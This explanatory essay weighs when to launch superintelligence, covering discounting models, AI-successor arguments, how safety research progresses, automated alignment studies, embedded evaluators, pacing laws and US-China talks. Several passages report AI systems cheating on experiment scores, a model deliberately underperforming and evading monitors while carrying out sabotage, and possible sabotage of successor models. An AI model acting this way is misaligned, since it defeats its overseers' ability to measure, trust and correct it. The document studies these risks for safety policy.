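The first is to discount the future, so that each year of life counts for about 3 percent less than the year before. The 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18. This makes a successful launch worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much, so people have less reason to risk an early launch.

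The second is to assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which makes launching more attractive and brings the date forward. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon. But even an unlimited improvement would not always justify launching immediately, because a failed launch would destroy the chance of that better life. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and safety progress is 10 percent a year, the best wait would still be about three and a half years.

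The third is to count each additional year for less as a life gets longer. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He uses a typical figure from health economics, which makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse that coin toss but accept one that multiplied this adjusted length by 2.6. Many people are probably more cautious than that and would want to wait longer than the table suggests.

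| Assumptions, from a launch risk of 50% | Best wait if safety progress is 10% a year | Best wait if it is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | None |
| The same, with additional years worth less and less | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

If safety progress is fairly fast, the choice of assumptions changes the wait by only a few years, but if progress is slow, it can change the answer from launching now to waiting for a generation.

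The best launch date also varies from person to person. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want a launch almost immediately at a risk of 50 percent, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, would therefore favour an earlier date than one that counted everyone equally.

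Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. On that view the young have the stronger claim, and they do better with a later launch. He argues that much of what makes old age unattractive is poor health, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Concern for relatives may make little difference overall, since grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people want an earlier one to save their parents.

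### If future generations count

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument on this subject, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), leads to the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay loses a vast amount of good. Yet he concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put safety before speed.

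The reason is that the future could last a very long time. Suppose a successful civilisation would flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of the future's value, while each percentage point of existential risk would lose a hundredth. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years.

A one-percentage-point reduction in risk wouldn't justify waiting millions of years, because at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, about ten years of waiting would cancel it. On the impersonal view, whether humanity reaches a good future matters far more than when, so the best wait in the 50 percent example is 39 years, according to Binder's formula.

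Many people care about both their own lives and the future of humanity. One reader of the 2026 paper tested how its results would change if people had a modest concern for future generations, enough to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for them. In the 50 percent example, this sacrifice would allow a wait of about 20 years instead of 9. Launch risk would fall from 19 to 7 percent, and humanity's chance of success would rise from 80 to 91 percent. The person-affecting date is therefore a poor guide for anyone who gives future people even moderate weight.

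The person-affecting view also has difficulty with choices that affect who will exist. The launch date will affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Suppose one policy leads to people in 2150 with barely good lives, and another leads to different people with wonderful lives. On a narrow version of the view, the first policy is not worse for anyone, since the people it produces would not otherwise have existed. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views. A growing number now accept the conclusion, and others have developed wider versions that avoid it.

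### Whether AI successors could carry value on

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that utilitarianism alone is not enough to support the impersonal case for delay. That case usually rests on the enormous value of the future and the claim that delay would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Barnett responds that, unlike an asteroid that destroys all complex life, AI systems that killed or disempowered humans might go on to build a great civilisation. If those systems were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian who gave no special weight to the human species would not regard the future as lost.

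He accepts that utilitarians could still have good reasons for delay, since AI systems might lack consciousness, suffer terribly or pursue worthless goals. But he says supporters of delay rarely defend these claims, and he suspects most of them simply want the human species to survive. He also thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, so he weighs the risk of extinction against the medical benefits of AI for them, and favours going faster if the risk is low.

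One critic replied that Barnett had given no evidence for the strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that its value was uncertain and could be far lower or far higher than that of a human one. Another critic said that people care about many things besides pleasant experiences, and that AI systems would probably not share those concerns. Barnett asked whose values the critic meant, given how much humans disagree.

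Barnett's argument works only if the successors' civilisation would be worth almost as much as a human one. Suppose that background catastrophes would leave no successors. In the 50 percent example, the best wait would fall from 39 years to 32 if the successors' civilisation had half the value of a human one, and to 16 if it had 90 percent. Launching today would be best only if it had at least 98 percent. Its value could be that high on average if a civilisation much better than ours were as likely as one much worse, but not knowing which is more likely does not show that they are equally likely.

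### What the catastrophe probability counts

For most of his paper, Bostrom treats the launch as killing either everyone or no one. In a footnote, he says the probability of catastrophe could also represent the expected share of people who die. A commenter thought this undermined the whole argument. If people would gain from a launch with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone, they would gain equally from a policy certain to kill 96 percent of them and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find that policy monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the launch, because the survivors could rebuild.

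Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He also saw a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to advance. A policy that killed most people would also create extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people consider bad in itself.

These replies explain why someone might reject the killing but accept the launch. They do less to answer the point about future generations, which Bostrom deliberately left out of the paper.

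The person-affecting calculation also counts different events from the impersonal one. An AI system that took permanent control of the world but spared everyone and cured their diseases would cause an existential catastrophe without shortening any lives. If half of all AI catastrophes were like this, a 50 percent risk of catastrophe at launch would be a 25 percent risk for someone counting deaths. The best wait for people alive today would then fall from about 9 years to 2.5. Bostrom similarly says that the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence may exceed the highest tolerable chance of extinction.

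But people who survive may still live badly. Other commenters feared that AI would leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, or give cruel rulers complete power over everyone else. For people who would rather die than live under such conditions, these outcomes are worse than the model's worst case and a reason to wait longer.

### Consent and what people want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper in *Full speed ahead!* for ignoring consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would effectively ban superintelligence. But he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

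Like Kulveit, Häggström doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent and find the question absurd. A defender of the model could say that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he does not favour a kind that would accept a 95 percent risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

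Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom's paper considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for later, which lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers will draw from it. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when there may be little time left.

Bostrom had answered similar criticisms in the online discussion of his paper. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications were worth working out. He had already worked out the implications of the impersonal view in several earlier papers. His answer to Kulveit, that the patient would still decide, also applies to consent. He agreed that others would probably quote the paper carelessly, as they had much of his other work.

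The paper's critics and defenders also discussed how much people care about the distant future. One critic noted that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave large debts to later ones. A defender of the paper cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked about it in simple terms.

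This evidence shows that most people value future generations less than *Astronomical Waste* would require, but not that they give future generations no weight, as the 2026 model assumes. Häggström's demand for consent is compatible with an early launch if most people would vote for one. But his guess about the average person suggests that they would not, at anything like the 19 percent risk at which waiting is no longer optimal in the model.

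### Medicine without general AI

The case for hurrying on behalf of people alive today depends on how soon they would otherwise die. If ordinary medicine halved their death rate, so that they had 80 years left on average, the stopping risk in the 50 percent example would fall from 19 percent to about 10 percent. The best wait would rise from 9 years to about 16.

Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, treatments will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. Most people could then expect to live another 50 years, so it might make sense to wait that long to launch superintelligence, by which time research would have made it very safe. Even if people stopped dying altogether, he thinks they might still want to launch it eventually to have better lives.

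Several commenters complained that the paper never estimates how likely a breakthrough in slowing ageing is, even though it models the pace of safety research in great detail. Some also suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a later launch. He said that research on ageing had progressed slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thought there was a fair chance that existing cryonics methods could already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them.

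Longer lives would hardly change the risk of extinction from war or engineered pandemics, so humanity's best wait in the 50 percent example would stay at about 39 years. Halving the death rate would therefore narrow the gap between the two dates from 30 years to about 23.

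## How fast safety research lowers the risk from AI

Most of the examples so far assume that research cuts launch risk by 10 percent of its value each year. This rate, r, is the least certain number in the timing model. Forecasters have produced differing estimates of the background hazard, but almost the only estimate of safety progress is McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year, which he called very uncertain.

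If launch risk is 50 percent today and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 11 years when safety research lowers launch risk at a rate (r) of 50 percent a year, 39 years at 10 percent and 170 years at 1 percent. Using a single rate assumes that each year of research removes the same share of the remaining risk, which may be wrong. That share could change over time, and how it changes can affect the best launch date as much as the speed of progress does.

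### Constant shares and constant steps

In Binder's formula, launch risk falls exponentially as research continues. This would make sense if the risk came from many separate flaws and researchers fixed a tenth of the remaining ones each year. If the risk started at 50 percent, the first year of research would remove almost five percentage points, and the fortieth would remove about a tenth of a point.

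McAleese assumes linear progress instead. He expects researchers to make the easiest discoveries first, which would slow progress over time. But he also expects more people to join the field, and their work to become more relevant as it becomes clearer what the first superintelligence will look like. He guesses that these effects roughly balance, so the risk falls steadily by one percentage point a year. Because each year of research then lowers the risk by about the same amount, humanity should wait the full 50 years if the launch risk starts at 50 percent and the background hazard is below 1 percent a year.

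McAleese adds that progress will be linear on average even if it is uneven. But the best launch date depends on when the risk falls, which the average doesn't show. Any path from 50 percent to zero in 50 years averages one percentage point a year, even if the risk stays at 50 percent until the final month.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) suggests a third shape. He considers one-off research problems, such as designing an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. He contrasts them with repetitive work like proofreading, where the time spent on two pages is enough to predict how long a book will take. To keep the model simple, he assumes that a certain total of work solves the problem completely and anything less achieves nothing.

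If nobody knows the scale of the problem, the solution is about as likely to need between 20 and 40 units of work as between 40 and 80, or between 80 and 160. Each doubling of the total effort therefore brings the same chance of success. If researchers have already spent z units without success, and the problem needs at most y, the chance that the next unit solves it is about:

1 / (z × ln(y / z))

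Suppose that researchers have done 20 years' worth of work, counted at today's pace, and that the problem needs at most 2,000 years' worth. They have about a 1.1 percent chance of solving it next year. After 100 years' worth of failure, the chance is about 0.3 percent. The first doubling takes 20 years and the next takes 40, so the same chance of success is spread over twice as many years. (The yearly chance eventually rises again as effort approaches the upper limit and few possibilities remain, but only after more than 700 years' worth of work.)

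Now suppose that alignment is a problem of this kind. Launching general AI without solving it carries a 50 percent risk, and launching with a solution carries none. After t more years of work at today's pace, launch risk is:

p(t) = 0.5 × ln(2,000 / (20 + t)) / ln(100)

Waiting 20 years lowers the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. Removing the next 7.5 points takes another 40 years, and the 7.5 after that take another 80. The best wait is about 131 years, after which launch risk is still about 28 percent.

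The table compares the shapes, with a launch risk of 50 percent today and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| Shape of progress | Risk removed in the first year | Best wait | Launch risk at that date | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 10% a year | 4.8 points | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| Exponential, 2% a year | 1 point | 118 years | 4.8% | 85% |
| Linear, 1 point a year | 1 point | 50 years | Zero | 95% |
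| Logarithmic | 0.5 points | 131 years | 28% | 63% |

Early results would do little to show whether progress is exponential or linear, even if launch risk could be measured directly. After ten years, the risk would be 40.9 percent with exponential progress of 2 percent a year and 40 percent with linear progress. Yet the right wait would be 118 years in the exponential case and 50 in the linear one. Nobody needs to settle this now, because waiting is worthwhile for at least the first few decades in every row.

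That agreement disappears if launch risk starts lower. In the main example, with launch risk at 10 percent, logarithmic progress would cut the best wait from 23 years to about four, and waiting those four years would raise humanity's chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks launch risk is moderate and alignment is a problem of unknown difficulty therefore has almost nothing to gain from delay.

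The 131-year wait also assumes that humanity picks a launch date in advance and keeps to it whether or not researchers have succeeded. If people could recognise a solution to alignment, they would do better to launch as soon as they had one. On the same figures, they should never launch without it, because the chance of finding it in any given year always exceeds the background hazard. This policy raises humanity's chance of success from 63 to 73 percent. But people would need a reliable way to tell that alignment is solved, which is hard if an AI system might behave well only during tests.

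Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that success is not always all-or-nothing. Partial progress on alignment could lower the risk before the problem was fully solved. In a later essay, he considered whole research fields, where many problems of different difficulty are open at once. The single-problem model also assumes that a solution exists. If there were a one in five chance that alignment is impossible, launch risk in this example could not fall below 10 percent without evidence that alignment is possible.

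### From effort to calendar time

The logarithmic example counts work in years at today's pace, but the number of researchers may grow. If the field did 10 percent more work each year than the year before, it would complete the full 2,000 years' worth in about 55 years. Waiting those 55 years would be best, and would give humanity about a 95 percent chance of success.

With this growth, risk falls almost linearly, because each doubling of total effort removes the same amount of risk and each doubling takes about the same time in a steadily growing field. Launch risk would fall by about half a point in the first year and later by about one point a year, which is McAleese's figure. His linear guess is therefore compatible with steep diminishing returns, as long as the field keeps growing. After 55 years, the field would have to do about 190 times as much work per year as it does now. Human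 researchers alone are unlikely to manage that, so most of the growth would probably have to come from AI.

Adding researchers speeds up safety research only if they can work in parallel. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. If it does, hiring ten times as many people would not produce a solution much sooner. AI systems that think faster than people could shorten some steps, but not experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

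### Amodei's year or two

In September, Amodei claimed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, assuming developers use that time to advance alignment. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception. Slowing down to study their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so he expects researchers to learn a great deal from them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his four uses for the time: running AI companies more carefully, improving alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

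Amodei explains why safety research is more productive than it used to be, but he doesn't estimate how productive it is. If a two-year delay would halve a 20 percent launch risk, r is about 35 percent a year. At that rate, the best delay for humanity would be about 12 years. So if a short delay would achieve a lot, that is also a reason for a much longer one, unless progress would slow sharply after the second year or rivals would catch up.

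His November essay makes a stronger claim, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that very small risks would require many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Both men could be right about the value of two years, since a large reduction can still leave a large risk. Research would have to halve launch risk about every four months to cut it from 50 percent to 1 percent in two years.

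The measures under discussion would delay AI by much less than two years. Lifland's modelling suggests that the industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay. Short delays can still be worthwhile. If launch risk is 50 percent and r is 10 percent a year, two months of research raises humanity's chance of success by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly a hundred times as much as the background hazard lowers it.

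Other writers doubt that anyone can predict when safety research will succeed. *We're not ready* describes alignment research as too young a field for anyone to predict its breakthroughs, and concludes that even decades of hard work might not be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that, apart from economic and social effects, safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but he doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

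### Automated alignment research

The most direct recent evidence on the productivity of safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. It tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, power seeking and inventing facts.

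For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure. The agents shared their findings and tried again. They never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model to copy a stronger one. The researchers also hid one further test from the agents to check that improvements extended beyond the tests the agents were working on.

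The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers in the study.

Those 28 researchers each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop a method. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the best automated method closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the humans. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

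However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents did so for hours. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and selecting the top score favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could search for promising methods and humans could refine them.

The check for whether training had damaged the models' other abilities was also fairly loose. All ten corrected models became worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points, but the drops were small enough to pass.

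Another experiment resembled the situation that developers expect to face, in which an AI system has to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The finished Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

These results show that AI can greatly speed up work on failures that researchers already know how to measure. Those failures may be a small part of the problem. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a research question can hold nearly all its difficulty, so that solving the other parts hardly helps. Suppose that measurable failures account for a fifth of a 50 percent launch risk and that agents eliminate them within a year. Launch risk falls to 40 percent, which looks like an r of more than 20 percent a year. But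 r could be close to zero the next year, because nobody could yet test for the remaining failures.

Chen and colleagues also worry that some serious failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where results are easier to measure. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but a system that tried harder to hide it might succeed.

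### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to tell whether the risk of launching a new model is falling. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

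But Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Like many recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI checks that text for signs of bad intentions. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Most of these tests included instructions to avoid detection, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary text.

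If a model misbehaves half as often as before, launching it may have become less risky. But if developers have also become less able to notice misbehavior, part of that gain may be lost, and later measurements of the gain become less trustworthy. Nobody knows how to combine the two changes into a single estimate of risk.

Company risk ratings do not measure r either. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would go off the rails from "very low" to "low". The models had also become more capable, so the higher rating does not mean that safety research had become less effective. Launch risk in the timing model concerns general AI itself, so measuring r would mean comparing the danger of launching the same system with this year's safety methods and with last year's.

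This evidence shows that some safety work is becoming faster and cheaper, which is a reason to expect r to be higher than it was in 2022. But none of it measures how much launch risk a year of research removes, so it is consistent with an r of either 2 percent or 20 percent.

### Whether early research transfers

Safety research before the launch has to use whatever models exist at the time. McAleese points out that experiments on the wrong kind of system may be irrelevant, and Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a stronger version of the same concern. Opponents of a pause add that it would leave researchers testing their ideas on outdated models.

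Anthropic's study gives some evidence that early work transfers. When the agents tried to stop a model from flattering users, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach that human researchers had published in 2023, the year Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little. In one experiment, agents that skipped the review of earlier research closed about 21 percent of the gap on this failure instead of 29 percent, although each figure comes from a single run. But flattery was already easy to observe in 2023, and research from that period may be much less useful against failures that appear only in more capable systems.

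The best wait can be longer when only part of the safety research applies to the final system. Suppose research would lower a 50 percent launch risk by 10 percent a year if all of it applied. If only half applies, the risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait rises from 39 years to about 65, and the chance of success drops from 95 to 92 percent. In this example, some waiting is worthwhile as long as more than 1 percent of the research applies, though close to that limit it gains almost nothing.

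The objection is stronger if developers can choose which years to spend on safety. If safety research becomes far more productive as models approach general AI, or once general AI exists (a possibility Gan also considers), a year of delay now could lower the risk much less than a year of delay later.

### Who does the research during a delay

Suppose general AI is four years away and a government slows all AI research, including safety research, to half speed. General AI then launches in eight years instead of four, but researchers have done no more safety work by then. Humanity has faced four extra years of background hazard with no benefit. If the government slows only capability research, the same delay doubles the amount of safety work done before launch.

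A delay could also change how many people work on safety. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, notes that a company that dropped out of the race could devote more of its resources to safety, though it would fall behind its rivals. If a delay doubled r, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk, from 10 to 20 percent a year, the best wait from a launch risk of 50 percent would fall from 39 years to 23, and humanity's chance of success would rise from 95 to 97 percent. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Such limits would free chips for safety research only if the rules distinguished it from other AI research, which is hard because many experiments that make a model safer also make it more useful.

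A pause could instead lower r, because AI companies employ many safety researchers and pay them with money that investors and customers provide for more capable models. A participant in the debate in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* doubts that the industry's present financial structure would survive a pause. If safety teams shrank by half, r might fall to 5 percent during the pause, when the extra time was supposed to be useful. Public funding could replace the lost money, but governments would have to arrange it before the pause began.

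Automation makes the balance between safety and capability research more important. If AI makes safety research five times as fast but capability research ten times as fast, developers reach general AI in a tenth of the time, with half as much safety work done as without AI's help. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time still matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. He considers automated research essential because human researchers are too few and too slow, so he warns that shutting down almost all AI development could prevent the research that a delay is meant to allow.

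## What institutions can be built in the time gained

Safety research lowers launch risk only if developers use the results. Suppose a known method would cut launch risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, but a developer in a hurry has an even chance of using it. Launch risk is then 7 percent, and a law that made every developer use the method would remove another 3 percentage points without any new research. So a year without new discoveries can still make the launch safer if people spend it building institutions such as laws, inspectorates and treaties.

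Institutions can also give someone other than the developer the power to refuse a dangerous launch, and they can weaken the pressure to race. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent risk if its rival does. If it expects the rival to rush, it has good reason to rush too. But if neither country rushes, the risk is only 10 percent, so a country that expects its rival to hold back has good reason to do the same, since rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, inspections that let each country see the other holding back could change what both do, even if nobody can punish cheating. Inspections would not restrain a government that thinks AI is harmless.

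### Gains that arrive on a date

Research may lower launch risk a little every month, but an inspection system protects nobody until it starts work. Suppose that a system for verifying what developers do takes two years to set up and then cuts launch risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, and that nothing else changes launch risk. Launching today gives humanity a 90 percent chance of success. Waiting two years gives exp(−2δ) × 0.92, which is higher as long as:

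δ < ½ × ln(0.92 / 0.90) ≈ 0.011

Waiting for the system therefore improves the chance of success if the background hazard is below about 1.1 percent a year. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the two-year wait raises the chance of success to 91.8 percent. Waiting only one year lowers it to 89.9 percent, because humanity faces an extra year of the hazard and still launches before the system is ready.

At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the wait is worthwhile if the system has more than about a 9 percent chance of being ready on time and working as intended. If developers are still a year from finishing general AI, the system requires only one year of delay, and the highest acceptable hazard doubles to 2.2 percent. If they are two years away, no delay is necessary, but people have to start building the system now.

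Such a system matters most to the decision to wait when safety research is slow. In the main example, if safety progress is only 0.1 percent a year, the prospect of such a system would justify waiting two years, when humanity should otherwise launch at once. If progress is 10 percent a year, humanity should wait 23 years even without the system, and a system that removed a fifth of the remaining risk would bring the best launch date forward by about two years.

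### Inspectors inside the companies

The first of the three steps Amodei proposed in September has advanced furthest. Under it, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

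Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor inside the company, long before any public release.

Anthropic took about a month to start giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and announced the start on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. Anthropic can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the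 removal was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited programme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

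Evaluators can start within weeks, but a six-week visit doesn't provide continuous supervision. They also need staff, money and good security. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Even a well-funded evaluator with full access can only report dangers, so someone else must have the power to act on its reports.

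### Laws and limits on pace

Laws can supply that power, and they usually take effect on fixed dates. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. Waiting from December 2026 until the Illinois audits begin would take about thirteen months. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the wait would be worthwhile if the audits lowered launch risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

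Requiring AI companies to publish information or pass audits may not make them safer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish their safety frameworks and evaluations of their models. It proposes that federal law add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. A federal law could also override state rules before they have had much effect. Anthropic supports an override limited to the safety functions that the federal law covers.

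Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The White House accord does not limit the rate of progress.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week in August, describes four ways the US government could impose such limits. The table lists them alongside what Gan thinks an inspector would have to observe.

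| Option | What companies would have to do | What inspectors would have to check | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | That no computing power trains or improves models | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How companies use their computing power | It gains most of its time at the less dangerous early stages |
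| Older models for research | Use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research | Which models do the research | Inspectors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep existential risk below a set level, such as 1 percent a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Companies will press assessors to report low risks |

The group suggests starting with the pause and then moving on to the harder options, using only one of the two middle ones. It considers the risk limit the best in principle because a company would have to slow down only when that made its work safer. In the group's illustrative example, a risk limit would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent, the full-speed figure Gan borrowed, to about 40 percent.

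A monthly limit does not cap the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months and 60 percent after 30. Regulators would have to tighten the limit if slower development made the dangerous period longer.

The AI Futures Project believes that the government could impose some limits today with almost no preparation. A reader replied on its blog that no existing statute mentions limits on training or computing power, and that Congress would take too long to pass one. If that is right, even the simplest pause would take a long time to put in place. Amodei made a similar complaint in June, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

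### Agreement with China

Amodei's third step is for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies cannot manage such risks alone and calls for a United Nations process on verification to begin before the next major leap in capability.

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover testing methods and ways to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the real questions were what counts as an "incident" and who would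 be at each end of the channel.

A hotline could lower the background hazard without making general AI safer. For example, if AI agents accidentally broke into a power grid, a hotline might help one government convince another that it had not ordered an attack. Lowering launch risk would probably require an agreement on what developers may build and a way to check that they comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for such agreements and recommends a treaty with special requirements for systems developed with more than a set amount of computing power.

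The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But even a small chance of a treaty might justify waiting. If a treaty would cut launch risk from 10 percent to 5 percent in four years, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the treaty had more than about a 7 percent chance of success.

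### What working brakes require

In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", meaning developing the ability to slow or stop AI development if evidence shows that safety requires it. He thinks this could work within one country much as aviation regulation does. A company would submit a detailed argument that its next system is safe, and a neutral regulator would decide whether it could proceed. The regulator would not build AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them.

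Judging whether an AI system is safe is harder between rival countries. International inspectors might need to see an American system's algorithms, and the United States would fear that some inspectors were working for China. Any secrets that leaked could help illegal projects catch up. Stopping all projects avoids this problem, but it leaves no way to approve a safe system later.

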